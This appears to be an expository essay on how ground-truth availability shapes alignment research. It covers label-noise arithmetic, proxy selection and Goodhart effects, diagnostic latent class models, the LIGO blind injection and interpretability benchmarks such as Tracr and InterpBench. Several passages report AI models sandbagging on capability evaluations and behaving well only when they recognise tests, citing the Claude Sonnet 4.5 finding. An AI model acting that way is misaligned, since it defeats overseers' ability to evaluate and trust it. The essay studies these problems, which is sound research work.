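# How the Availability of Ground Truth Shapes Alignment Research

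## What ground truth means and the four methods that need it

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems act as the people who build and use them intend. Researchers judge its methods by testing them, and a test needs correct answers to score against. Correct answers are easy to get for some questions. A proof checker, for example, is a program that verifies a formal mathematical argument step by step and accepts or rejects it without relying on anyone's judgment. No comparable procedure exists for the statement "this model is honest". A researcher can question the model, read the reasoning it writes out or inspect its internal activity, but none of these gives conclusive evidence.

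The difference affects training as well as testing. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) attributes much of the recent success of AI in mathematics to a simple method: developers specify the outcome they want, reward it and let the model learn how to reach it. This suits mathematics because people can say precisely what counts as correct and verify it independently. In other domains the reward is often a proxy, and a model can get better at earning it without getting better at the intended task. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar distinction between capabilities and alignment research. Capabilities researchers train a model, score it on a benchmark, adjust the training and repeat. Alignment researchers would need to see whether a deployed model takes harmful actions, and they cannot safely run that experiment on a model capable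 of serious harm.

*Ground truth* is the fact that a method should get right, and it holds whatever the method outputs. It is *exact* when construction, execution or proof settles it, so that scoring needs no judgement. *Reference labels* are the recorded answers that researchers score a method against. If a dataset marks a sentence as true because two of three annotators thought so, that mark is the reference label, and the ground truth is whether the sentence is true. A method can match one and miss the other. This difference is easy to overlook. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses "reference circuit" both for mechanisms that researchers built into a network and for mechanisms that earlier work reported finding in one, though only the built-in kind is exact.

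A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that researchers use in place of a ground truth they cannot observe. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) gives an example. Nobody can directly observe the reasoning that leads a language model to its answer, so every measure of whether its written reasoning reflects that process is a proxy.

### From exact answers to disputed ones

Exact ground truth is the best case. Code runs or crashes, and the alignment researcher Jan Leike points out in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (2023) that anyone can see who won a chess game without understanding the strategy. But a check is exact only about what it tests, so a program may pass every test its developers supplied and still fail on an input they never thought of. A precise number also doesn't make a question exact. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith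 uses the phrase "number go up" for domains with a crisp metric, and his examples from alignment include scores for honesty and harmlessness. Such a score precisely measures performance on one test, so it is a proxy for honesty or harmlessness.

Other questions have a definite answer that arrives late or is hard to get. A forecast has a ground truth, but nobody knows it when they must decide whether to trust the forecast. It may take years to find out whether a business strategy makes money. Sometimes getting the answer means risking the harm the question is about. Leike (2024), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of asking whether an AI agent's long series of actions injures someone. Letting the actions play out would answer the question, but he does not want to run that evaluation.

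Where neither a check nor an outcome is available, people rely on expert judgement. Bowkis and colleagues distinguish whether a task has clear criteria from whether people judge it reliably. They call a task "fuzzy" if it is hard to specify exactly what makes an answer right. Deciding whether an image contains a bus is fuzzy in this sense, but people do it easily. Deciding what a set of experiments implies about a model's safety is also fuzzy, and human judgement can fail systematically on that kind of task. Their historical example is the luminiferous aether, a supposed medium for light waves that nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted without good evidence. Polling more physicists in 1880 would have made the labels less noisy without correcting the error they shared.

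In the most extreme cases, people disagree about what a right answer would be. *Scalable agent alignment* (Leike, 2019) lists several such questions: whose preferences an agent should follow, how to aggregate the preferences of different users, and how to trade them off. Hiring more annotators measures such a disagreement more accurately but doesn't resolve it. Some labels for deception and hidden knowledge have the same problem, because researchers disagree about what it takes for a model to know something or to lie.

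These grades depend as much on the available tools as on the subject. Carlsmith notes that relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but physicists could evaluate it through its predictions and mathematics. He adds that some theoretical worries about AI, such as deceptive behaviour, became testable by experiment as models grew more capable.

### Four methods and their questions

Interpretability researchers want to know what a network computes. In mechanistic interpretability, they look for the components that produce a given behaviour and try to state the algorithm those components carry out. They usually test a component by switching it off or replacing its signal and seeing whether the output changes. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) object in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that a change in output shows that a component matters but not what it does. The measurement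 is also less reliable than it looks, since other parts of the network may partly compensate for the missing component. Sun and Toneva (2026) say in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* that the field lacks even a precise notion of what would make an interpretation valid.

Researchers can know the correct output of a task for every input and still not know how a network computes it. This happened with networks trained on group operations, which are abstract rules for combining two elements into a third. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recount how one team explained the learned algorithm in 2023, a second team judged that explanation incomplete in 2024 and offered its own, and a third showed in 2025 that both were incomplete and proposed a broader framework. Barez and colleagues leave open whether mechanistic explanations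 "admit objective ground truth" at all.

Scalable oversight uses AI systems to help an overseer, meaning the person or model judging a piece of work, decide whether the work is right when the overseer can't check it unaided. For example, if one model writes a large code base, a second can point out possible bugs. The human then only has to confirm each bug, which is easier than finding it. In debate, another method, two models argue opposite sides before a judge. Leike's 2024 talk describes the whole problem as sorting outputs into two classes without labels, where the ground truth is "out there somewhere" but researchers can build only proxies for it. This makes debate hard to test, because an experimenter needs the right answer to know whether the judge reached it, and debate is used when that answer is missing.

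Reward modelling tries to measure whether an output is what people want. Annotators compare pairs of outputs, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and developers use its score to train another model. A reward model that predicts every comparison correctly has matched its reference labels, but it has captured what people want only if the annotators understood the outputs and represented the right people. The comparisons cannot establish either condition. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) extends this point to oversight: a training signal that comes from people or models judging behaviour has the same limits as the procedure that collected the judgements.

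Dangerous-capability evaluations test the most a model could do, for instance in breaking into computer systems. Individual items can have exact scores, because an attack on a test machine either works or doesn't. A success shows that the model has at least that much ability, but repeated failures don't by themselves show the limit of its ability, because they have several possible explanations. There may be too few examples of good work to learn from, developers may have put too little effort into the tools and training for that particular task, or the model may be deliberately holding back, which researchers call sandbagging. Carlsmith discusses these explanations for the case of getting research out of a capable model, and they also apply here.

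### Leike's three requirements and the substitutes

In his 2023 talk, Leike set three requirements for tasks used to test such methods, with scalable oversight in mind. The tasks should come from the real world, so that researchers measure something that exists outside the experiment. They should be too difficult for humans to judge directly, since otherwise the overseer does not need help. And there must be some ground truth, or another way to check the result. He immediately added that "this is the whole problem", because real tasks that humans cannot judge directly usually have no answer key.

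When ground truth is unavailable, researchers use *substitutes*, which are test settings designed to have it. They hope the results carry over to settings without ground truth, but every substitute involves a trade-off.

Sandwiching uses tasks that are not difficult for experts. Non-experts supervise a model on a task where it outdoes them, and researchers score the outcome using experts or withheld labels. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) centres the design on tasks at which human specialists succeed but unaided people and the general AI systems of the time fail. Leike accepts the approach but sees a limit to it, since at some point there will be no better-informed human left to hire. Bowkis and colleagues suggest another source of answers, which is research completed after the model's training data ends. This provides real problems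 whose solutions the model has not seen, but they are still problems that humans were able to solve.

Synthetic tasks give up realism, but because researchers build the task or the network themselves, they can compute the right answer and make the task as hard as they like. Carlsmith imagines AI forecasters studying a simulated civilisation, which researchers would then run forward to see who was right. Researchers disagree about how much can be learned about real systems from such results. In *A pragmatic vision for interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team holds work on toy models to a higher standard of justification because an investigator can too easily end up studying quirks that will not generalise.

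In the planted-behaviour method, researchers train a flaw into a model and then see whether others can find it, so the flaw does not arise naturally. The DeepMind team's doubts apply to these models too. Leike's favourite design applies the same idea to single answers. An experimenter takes a real question and a model's real response, then adds a subtle error to a copy of the response. Evaluators see either the original or the altered version, chosen at random, and work with or without AI assistance. The experimenter need not know how good the original was, only that the copy is worse. A member of Leike's audience pointed out that an evaluator might detect the signs of tampering without finding the error. Leike conceded that removing such clues could be difficult, and in 2024 he still described natural-looking flaws as hard to produce.

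### The claim and its rivals

The four methods differ in how good their ground-truth answers are, which may explain much of the apparent difference in their success. Researchers can use good answers as a training signal to make a method work better, or use them in evaluation to show that a method already works.

Several writers have come close to this view. Carlsmith sorts research into work with crisp metrics, normal empirical science, and conceptual work that people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing. In the LessWrong discussion of *Can we safely automate alignment research*, one commenter called this sorting a distraction and said the spectrum from easy-to-verify to hard-to-verify progress is what matters. Carlsmith accepted this, provided one also says what makes progress easy to verify, and he named empirical feedback and formal methods among the main factors. Redwood Research's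 *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, from April 2026, attributes most of current models' misbehaviour to training rewards based on poor grading of hard-to-check tasks. The post presents this as an expectation and leaves open how much of the problem would survive perfect grading. These are arguments from experience, and none of them measures how much of the difference between methods comes from the quality of answers.

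Task difficulty could explain the same pattern. A network simple enough for researchers to know how it works is probably also easier to interpret, so success on it may be due more to its simplicity than to the availability of ground truth. Chess is hard to play well but trivial to score, so a difficult task can still have ground truth. A fair comparison would hold the task fixed and change only the labels, for example by scoring the same mathematics problems once by exact answer and once by human opinion.

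Optimisation pressure is a second rival explanation. Labels with a few errors may be good enough for measuring a model but still dangerous for training one. Bowkis and colleagues argue that training for human approval concentrates the remaining mistakes among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. The DeepMind team gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, which would score well on a benchmark full of them but miss strategic deception. This explanation overlaps with the claim, because optimisation pressure causes harm where the labels are wrong. Researchers can separate the two by keeping the labels the same and varying how hard a model trains against them.

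The last rival explanation is a change of setting, and better answers may not help with it at all. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%. According to the DeepMind team, the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well in them. When Anthropic's researchers partly suppressed that recognition by altering the model's internal activity, the rate rose to roughly 8%. The graders could have labelled every transcript correctly, since the model did behave well when it recognised the tests. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) therefore asks researchers to tie each claim about alignment to the level of evidence behind it. Testing this explanation directly requires exact answers in both settings, so that labelling errors cannot explain a drop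 in a method's score from one to the other.

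## What a test can show when its reference labels are wrong or come from a substitute

A good method can get a misleading result because the answers researchers score it against are wrong, or because those answers are right but come from a setting unlike the one that matters. Researchers can work out the effect of wrong answers on a score with simple arithmetic. The second problem is older than AI, and physicists and philosophers of science have argued for decades about how to check an instrument built to detect something nobody has yet observed.

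### Errors in the labels

Take a set of yes/no questions. A method answers a share *a* of them correctly, which is its true accuracy, and the reference labels are wrong on a share *e*. Assume that the errors are independent, so the method is no more likely to be wrong where the label is wrong. The method earns a point whenever its answer matches the label. Either both are right, with probability a(1 − e), or both are wrong, with probability (1 − a)e. Two wrong answers always match here, because a yes/no question has only one wrong answer. This gives

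apparent accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

If a = 0.9 and e = 0.2, the method scores 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74. Even a perfect method would score only 0.80, because it is marked wrong on every question with a wrong label. A different method that is also 90% accurate would score 0.90 on a test with exact answers, and the 16-point difference between the two results would come entirely from the labels.

The same formula can be written as e + a(1 − 2e). As long as e is below one half, a higher true accuracy gives a higher expected score, so independent errors preserve the ranking of methods. But they shrink the differences between expected scores, to 60% of their true size at e = 0.2 and to zero at e = 0.5. A researcher who knows e can correct a score by subtracting e and dividing by 1 − 2e, which turns 0.74 back into 0.9.

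Compression also makes real differences harder to detect. Suppose two methods have true accuracies of 0.90 and 0.85, and researchers test each on its own set of 1,000 questions. With exact labels, the expected gap is about 3.4 standard errors, which would rarely occur by chance. With e = 0.2, the gap falls to about 1.5 standard errors, and the researchers would need roughly five times as many questions to bring it back to 3.4.

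When the method and the labeller make the same mistakes, the method's apparent accuracy rises. Let *c* be the share of questions on which both are wrong. The apparent accuracy is then a − e + 2c, however the errors are related. If 20% of the labels are wrong, four methods would score as follows.

| Method | True accuracy | Both method and label wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.80 |
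| Errors independent of the labeller's | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.74 |
| Half its errors shared with the labeller | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Copies the labeller exactly | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.00 |

The method that copies the labeller's mistakes gets a perfect score, higher than that of the method that makes no mistakes. The method that shares half its errors with the labeller also scores higher than a more accurate method. In general, a less accurate method scores higher when the share of items that it and the labeller both get wrong exceeds the more accurate method's share by more than half the difference in their true accuracy.

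Poor labels can therefore hide a method's success or make a failure look like one. The labeller and the method can make the same errors independently, since a hard question may mislead both. The risk is greatest when training and test labels come from the same source. For instance, a reward model can learn its annotators' mistakes and then score well on further choices by the same people.

*How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) reports on a model called Laya that was trained and tested on labels from the same language model, so both sets of labels carry the same kind of error. An independent labeller disagreed with the test labels on 37 items, about 3.5% of the total. Laya scored 86.9%, and would have scored 88.0% if matching either labeller had counted as correct. In 89% of Laya's errors, the independent labeller agreed with the test label. Label errors therefore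 seem to explain few of Laya's mistakes, though two labellers can agree and both be wrong.

The pattern of the errors mattered more than their number. The researchers added errors to the training labels and estimated from the results that random errors at a rate of 3.5% would lower Laya's accuracy by about 0.1 points. Errors that mixed up easily confused answers would lower it by about 1.3 points at the same rate.

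### Choosing the best by a proxy

Researchers also use scores to choose among candidates. They may sample many answers from a model and keep the one with the highest score, which is called best-of-N, or they may compare many methods and adopt the one that scores highest. Choosing this way makes scoring errors matter more, because a candidate can win by being good or by receiving a score that is too high.

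Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, prove a result for the simplest case. Each of N candidates has a true value G and a proxy score P. The two are jointly normal with correlation *r*, and each has mean zero and standard deviation one. It follows that

G = rP + √(1 − r²) Z

where Z is another normal variable with mean zero, independent of all the proxy scores. Whoever picks the candidate with the highest P learns nothing about Z, so Z still averages zero for the winner. The winner's expected true value is therefore r times the expected highest proxy score. Perfect selection would pick the highest G instead. Since G and P have the same distribution, the expected highest G equals the expected highest P, and choosing by the proxy gains exactly r times what perfect selection would gain.

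The best of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution lies about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean on average. If the proxy and the true value have a correlation of r = 0.5, choosing the candidate with the highest proxy score gains about 1.25 standard deviations in true value, while its proxy score averages about 2.5. With 1,000 candidates, the gain is about 1.6 and the score about 3.2. In this model, more selection keeps improving the result, but the score overstates it by a growing amount. Making up for a weak proxy this way also takes many more candidates. At r = 0.5, it takes between 500 and 600 to match a perfect choice among ten.

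The result assumes that the candidates are independent draws from the same population and that their expected true value rises linearly with the proxy score, even among the highest scores, where the selected candidate comes from. The comparison with perfect selection also requires true values and proxy scores to have distributions of the same shape. Finally, the result assumes that the candidates are not adapted to the proxy, which is reasonable when sampling from a fixed model but not when training one.

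Reddy and Karmakar's tests show how much these assumptions matter. In an artificial programming task, a learned verifier with a correlation of about 0.50 achieved 32% of what perfect selection did with 4,096 candidates. Language models judging real code had a correlation of about 0.12 with the true results, yet achieved 74% with 32 candidates. The discrepancy arises partly because selection uses only the order of the scores, while ordinary correlation also depends on their spacing. When Reddy and Karmakar estimated the correlation from ranks and used the actual distribution of true values, their predictions for the language-model judges had a median error of 4.1%. This version still assumes that the ranks are related as those of jointly normal variables would be.

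In the normal model, choosing by a positively correlated proxy never makes the expected result worse. In experiments on reward overoptimisation, however, the true reward can rise and then fall as selection by a reward model continues. One possible cause is heavy-tailed errors, meaning that extreme errors are much more common than in a normal distribution.

Suppose that almost all true values lie between −4 and 4, and that proxy scores equal the true values except for one candidate in a thousand, whose score has an error of random size in the hundreds. Among ten candidates there is usually no such error, so the one with the highest proxy score is the best. Among 10,000 there are about ten such errors, and the candidate with the largest is selected. On average, its true value is no better than a random candidate's, while selecting by true value would have gained about 3.9 standard deviations.

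*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) studies this difference in general. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being good when people optimise for it. When the proxy's error is normally distributed, the correlation between proxy and goal weakens only very slowly as selection gets stricter. When the error follows a power law, which has a heavy tail, the correlation can become negative. In the heavy-tailed case the paper analyses, safely selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995.

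That analysis does not cover errors whose size depends on the true value, but *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) does. In its normal case, the expected true value keeps growing as the proxy score rises, even though the correlation between them goes to zero. In its heavy-tailed case, the expected true value falls to zero, the lowest value the goal can take in that model, so selecting strictly on the proxy is worse than choosing at random.

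A high correlation between a proxy and ground truth on ordinary outputs is therefore weak evidence that the proxy is safe to optimise. Researchers need ground truth for the outputs with the highest proxy scores, which are rare in an ordinary test set.

### Estimating accuracy without a perfect reference

Medical researchers often have to evaluate a test without a perfect reference to compare it with. Studies of new malaria tests, for example, use expert microscopy as the gold standard, although the accuracy of an individual microscopist is usually unknown. *Using a Web-Based Application to Define the Accuracy of Diagnostic Tests* warns that ignoring the reference's errors can make a new test look less accurate than it is, just as the method above scored 0.74 despite being right 90% of the time.

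The statisticians Hui and Walter found a way to estimate the accuracy of two imperfect tests without knowing who is sick. Researchers give both tests to people from two populations. Each test has a sensitivity, the share of sick people it flags, and a specificity, the share of healthy people it clears. That makes four unknowns, and the prevalence, or share of sick people, in each population adds two more.

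In each population, people fall into four groups: positive on both tests, on the first only, on the second only, or on neither. The four shares add up to one, so each population supplies three independent numbers. Two populations supply six, enough to solve for six unknowns. *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* gives the equation for two positive results, where Se is sensitivity, Sp is specificity and p is prevalence:

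P(both positive) = Se₁ Se₂ p + (1 − Sp₁)(1 − Sp₂)(1 − p)

The first term covers sick individuals that both tests flag, and the second covers healthy ones that both flag by mistake. The other three groups have similar equations.

For this to work, the prevalence must differ between the populations, because otherwise the second population adds no new information. Each test must have the same sensitivity and specificity in both. The tests must also be conditionally independent, meaning that among people with the same true status, one test's result doesn't help predict the other's. Researchers also have to assume that the tests do better than chance, because the same data would fit equally well if the labels "sick" and "healthy" were reversed.

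The calculation relies on conditional independence, which means that among people with the same disease status, one test's errors are unrelated to the other's. If this holds, the tests agree more often than chance only because both respond to the disease. The share of people with two positive results then exceeds the share expected by chance by exactly p(1 − p)(Se₁ + Sp₁ − 1)(Se₂ + Sp₂ − 1), where p is the prevalence and Se and Sp are each test's sensitivity and specificity, so the extra agreement gives information about accuracy. If the tests share errors, those errors also make them agree, and the calculation can overestimate their accuracy. For example, two tests that are each right 80% of the time and make identical mistakes agree on everyone, so their results are exactly what two perfect tests could produce.

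Shared errors are common. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* gives two reasons: tests may measure the same biomarker, and all of them may be more sensitive to severe cases than to mild ones, or the reverse. With two tests and two populations, researchers need all six numbers for the estimates and have none left to check the conditional independence assumption. More tests can make a check possible. *Latent class models for Echinococcus multilocularis diagnosis in foxes in Switzerland* reports Hui and Walter's condition that R tests need at least R/(2^(R−1) − 1) populations, so three tests need only one. In two populations, three tests supply 14 numbers for eight unknowns, and researchers can use the six spare numbers to detect a poor fit. Even so, *Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracies for Brachyspira hyodysenteriae* cautions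 that the estimates always depend to some extent on the model researchers choose.

*Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (2023) similarly assumes independent errors to evaluate classifiers that act as judges. If researchers treat the majority vote as the truth, they always get a plausible accuracy for each judge, even when the vote is wrong. An estimate that assumes independent errors, however, can be an impossible number. A judge's real accuracy on a finite test must lie between zero and one and be a ratio of two whole numbers, so any other result is a sign that an assumption has failed. This check can miss failures, because judges that make identical mistakes agree on every item, just as perfect judges do. Language models trained on similar data may make nearly identical mistakes, much like medical tests that measure the same biomarker.

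### The experimenter's regress

Even a correct Hui–Walter estimate only shows how well two tests detect whatever makes them agree, which may not be the disease. The sociologist Harry Collins raised the same kind of doubt about scientific instruments in his 1985 book *Changing Order*. His main case was the early search for gravitational waves, tiny distortions of space that Einstein's theory of general relativity predicts. The physicist Joseph Weber claimed to have detected them, but six other experiments found nothing.

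To decide who was right, physicists needed to know which detectors worked. A working detector is one that gives the correct result, but the physicists disagreed about what the correct result was. Collins called this circle the *experimenter's regress*. He thought that no formal criteria break it, and that scientists end it by negotiation, where their careers, their social interests and the usefulness of a result for future work influence the outcome.

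The circle does not arise when anyone can see success directly. Collins also studied a physicist who struggled to copy a particular type of laser. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics*, Collins accepted that nobody doubted whether such a laser was working, because a working one could vaporise concrete. The laser builder therefore had something close to exact ground truth, which Weber and his critics lacked.

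The philosopher of physics Allan Franklin replied that physicists can calibrate an instrument by testing it on a *surrogate signal*, which they produce themselves and therefore know is there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998), which presents Franklin's side of the debate, describes how Weber's critics sent acoustic pulses of known energy into their detectors and found them in the output. Neither Weber nor his critics could detect such pulses using his analysis procedure. The critics also doubted Weber because a programming error had created false coincidences between his two detectors, and because he had reported coincidences between recordings made four hours apart.

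Surrogates are especially useful when an experiment finds nothing. Franklin (2004), in *Doing Much About Nothing*, calls them perhaps the most typical way for physicists to show that their apparatus would have detected an effect if it had been present. An alignment researcher who searches a model for hidden goals and finds none also needs to show that the search could have detected them, and can test it using a planted behaviour as the surrogate.

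Physicists calibrated some of the detectors with electrostatic pulses, but Collins objects that such a force may not mimic a gravitational wave. He thinks Weber could have defended his claim for longer by rejecting that calibration. He also denies ever calling Weber's critics irrational.

Franklin considers the case atypical. He argues that the surrogate is clearly adequate in most physics experiments, and that when its adequacy is in doubt, physicists work hard to demonstrate it. Weber suggested that real gravitational-wave pulses, unlike the surrogate, lasted longer than expected, and that his procedure was better at finding long pulses. His critics then searched their own data for long pulses and also ran his procedure on it, but found nothing.

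This exchange partly supports both sides. Collins is right that calibration did not force Weber to give up. But once Weber named a way the surrogate might differ from the real signal, other physicists could investigate it. Boyd's *Epistemology of Experimental Physics* gives a general account that fits this case. Calibration relies on earlier procedures, which rely on still earlier ones, and physicists stop the chain by adopting tentative assumptions. They can revise those assumptions if later results conflict with them.

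### LIGO's blind injection

Before the Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory (LIGO) had detected a gravitational wave, its researchers and those of the Virgo detector in Italy agreed to a blind test. A few selected members could secretly add fake signals to the data, or add none, and would keep a record of what they had done in a sealed envelope until the analysis was complete.

On 16 September 2010 the detectors picked up a strong signal of the kind expected from two merging stars or black holes. *Search for Gravitational Waves from Low Mass Compact Binary Coalescence* (Abadie, Abbott and colleagues, 2011) explains how the analysts estimated how often noise alone would produce a similar event. They shifted one detector's recording in time relative to the other's, by more than a gravitational wave needs to travel between the sites. Any event that still appeared in both recordings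 at once had to be a coincidence. From many such shifts, they estimated that noise would produce such an event less than once in 7,000 years.

The analysts knew that the time-shifted recordings contained no joint signal, and their colleagues knew that the injection had added one. Testing a detector requires both kinds of case, since a detector that always raises the alarm would find every injection. Yet the shifted recordings still contained some of the candidate's signal. Five shifted events were at least as strong as the candidate, and in all five the candidate's own signal at Hanford happened to line up with noise at Livingston. Weinstein (2017), in *Searching for Gravitational Waves with LIGO*, says he knows of no right answer to whether analysts should remove such events. Keeping them contaminates the estimate, but removing them uses knowledge that a blind analysis should not use.

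The researchers wrote a paper announcing the discovery and voted unanimously that the evidence was good enough. On 14 March 2011 they opened the envelope and learned that the signal was fake.

The analysts had found the injection, but some of their details did not match the envelope. They thought the signal looked like two black holes in the direction of the constellation Canis Major, while the injection team had meant to imitate a neutron star and a black hole elsewhere in the sky. According to LIGO, the injection software was at fault because it used an outdated model of the signal and had a sign error in the part that drove one detector. After correcting these errors, the analysts easily recovered the intended values. Ground truth by construction is exact only if the construction did what its builders think it did. Scoring the analysis strictly against the envelope would have marked the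 analysts wrong for reading the signal they actually received.

A single injection is also of little use for estimating how often a search would miss real signals. To measure that, Abadie and colleagues added large numbers of simulated signals to the recorded data and calculated what share the search found at each distance. The blind injection tested whether hundreds of people would judge the evidence well when they did not know the answer. Weinstein describes it as a check on confirmation bias, because it gave every scientist a reason to doubt their first belief, whether they expected a discovery or a fake.

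### From substitute to target

The successful recovery and the improvements to the search gave Abadie and colleagues confidence that the upgraded detectors would find real signals. Every use of a substitute in alignment research relies on the same reasoning, which has four premises.

1. **Known answers.** Researchers know the correct answers in the substitute.
2. **Success.** The method finds those answers, and neither chance nor accidental clues explain why.
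3. **Similarity.** The substitute resembles the target in every feature that the method's success depends on. *Later evidence must support this premise.*
4. **Same use.** Researchers apply the method to the target as they did in the test, without optimising harder against it.

If all four hold, the method will probably do about as well on the target as it did on the substitute.

Researchers can check most of this themselves. They can inspect how they built the substitute, as the LIGO team did when it found the software errors, add control cases in which there is nothing to find, and record how hard they optimise. But more tests in the substitute cannot establish that it is similar to the target setting, because the answers there are still missing.

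Suppose a method succeeds 90% of the time on a substitute, and researchers are 60% confident in the similarity premise and would expect 20% success on the target if it were false. Overall, they should expect the method to succeed on the target 62% of the time (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2). Running ten times as many tests on the same substitute would make the 90% success rate more precise but would not change their 60% confidence in the premise.

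LIGO's researchers had unusually good reason for confidence before any real detection. They could use general relativity to predict what the signal should look like, and they could imitate it by moving the detectors' mirrors. But LIGO warned after the exercise that the first real detection might look nothing like the exercise. Statistics could not settle whether an event was a real signal either because, as Weinstein notes, if gravitational waves did not exist, every event would be noise, however improbable it seemed.

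The evidence came on 14 September 2015, when the upgraded detectors recorded a signal from two merging black holes. The researchers first checked that it was not another injection. The records of injected signals were empty, and nobody could work out how a colleague could have faked the event without leaving traces. The search that first identified it made very few assumptions about the shape of a signal. A search that looks only for the predicted shape can find only signals that resemble the surrogate, so its detections would be weak evidence that real signals resemble it. The searches based on the predicted shapes then found the same event.

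Alignment researchers have no theory that specifies what deception in a future model would look like, and they disagree about whether planted behaviours resemble those that arise in ordinary training. They can still gather evidence about the resemblance. They can wait for target cases whose answers become known later, as LIGO did. They can also vary the substitute in the respects that critics consider important and see whether the method's success changes, as Weber's critics did with long pulses. A third option is to use several substitutes with different weaknesses. The philosopher Ian Hacking made a similar argument about microscopes, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If very different kinds of microscope show the same dots in a cell, it would be an extraordinary coincidence for all of them to have produced the dots by error. The argument is weaker if the substitutes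 share a flaw, just as two medical tests with shared errors cannot confirm each other's results.

Predicting failure on the target from failure on the substitute requires a weaker similarity premise than predicting success from success. If the substitute is at least as easy as the target, a method that fails on it will probably fail on the target too, even if the two differ in many other ways. Weber's difficulty with the calibration pulses counted against him for this reason. He tried to show that the calibration had been the harder test by suggesting that real pulses were longer and therefore easier for his procedure to find.

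## Interpretability tested on networks with known workings

Interpretability researchers can test their methods on networks they build themselves, whose workings they already know. The researcher Jessica Rumbelow has explained that they need such networks because they otherwise have nothing to compare an interpretation with. A useful interpretation falls somewhere between the network's parameters, which describe exactly what it does but which nobody can read, and a statement like "this model classifies cats", which is easy to read but leaves out how the model does it.

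Suppose one method indicates that a cat classifier relies on ears and whiskers, and another that it relies on eyes and tails. Both explanations are plausible, and both could be false. Sanity checks can rule out obviously broken methods, but if both methods pass, the checks can't show which explanation, if either, is correct. Many researchers judge an interpretation by whether it looks sensible to them. Rumbelow considers this a terrible way to evaluate methods, because a network may not work the way a person would expect.

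She proposed testing methods on a model simple enough to understand completely, such as a network that only sums its inputs. This network can be used to test saliency methods, which assign each input a share of the responsibility for the output. If the inputs are 3, 0 and 5, the output is 8 and the correct shares are 3, 0 and 5. The researcher can compare a method's answer with these shares and see exactly where it is wrong.

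Even this test depends on what the researcher means by responsibility. A method that measures how strongly the output reacts to a small change in each input would return 1, 1 and 1. It would fail Rumbelow's test, even though those values correctly measure sensitivity. A reader replied to her with a more general version of this point, that checking whether a method has found a network's representation of a car requires a precise concept of a car. Toy problems have good ground truth because researchers already know every concept involved. The reader also warned that real networks may differ from toy ones in the kind of complexity as well as the amount.

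### Compiling programs and training networks to match them

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) extended the idea from sums to whole algorithms. Its compiler turns a readable program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind language models. A transformer processes a sequence of tokens, such as words or letters. Its attention layers move information between positions in the sequence, and its other layers, called MLPs, compute on each position separately. All the layers read from and write to a shared set of numbers called the residual stream.

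One example program computes, at each position, what fraction of the letters so far are "x". The compiler breaks the program into operations and works out which values each can produce. It then translates operations on single positions into MLPs and operations that combine positions into attention. In the finished network, an MLP marks each letter as "x" or not, and an attention layer averages those marks. Each variable gets its own dimensions in the residual stream, so anyone can look up where the network stores it.

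Compiled networks also use more dimensions than they need. The one for counting "x" has a 14-dimensional residual stream, which Lindner and colleagues compressed to six dimensions with almost no loss of performance. When they compressed a network that sorts numbers, its answers stayed almost perfect but its internal activity no longer matched the original. The compiled network gave each possible target position its own dimension, while the compressed one apparently stored the position as a single number. After a little training, the original program therefore no longer exactly described the network, and this could not be detected from the outputs.

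Most weights in a compiled network are zero, which makes it very unlike an ordinary trained network. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) tried to make networks that look more like trained ones but whose algorithm is still known. They trained new networks to follow compiled ones, using a technique called interchange intervention. They ran the new network on one input but replaced one component's signal with the signal it would have sent for another input. Making the same swap in the compiled network gave the correct output, which they trained the new network to produce.

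This alone isn't enough. Gupta and colleagues found that components with no assigned role still contributed to the answer, so they added a second penalty, which applies whenever swapping the signal from an unassigned component changes the output. The resulting benchmark has 86 networks, 85 based on compiled programs and one on a circuit that earlier researchers had described in GPT-2, an early language model.

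The 16 main networks passed both kinds of swap test every time on held-out inputs. Replacing signals with their averages also gave the expected result, but replacing them with zeros did not, because some components outside the intended circuit then affected the output. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the built-in circuits may not be entirely accurate, but note that many researchers consider zeros an unreliable replacement. So the ground truth is exact for the kinds of intervention used in training and less certain for others.

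InterpBench used these networks to compare methods that search for circuits automatically. ACDC removes connections and measures the effect. Subnetwork Probing trains a mask that selects which parts to keep. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates each connection's effect from gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes. EAP-IG refines this estimate by combining gradients from several points. Earlier tests, which relied largely on circuits found by people, had not clearly shown whether ACDC or Subnetwork Probing was better. On InterpBench, ACDC was better (p ≈ 0.0004). The difference between ACDC and EAP-IG was not statistically significant, and ordinary EAP did badly.

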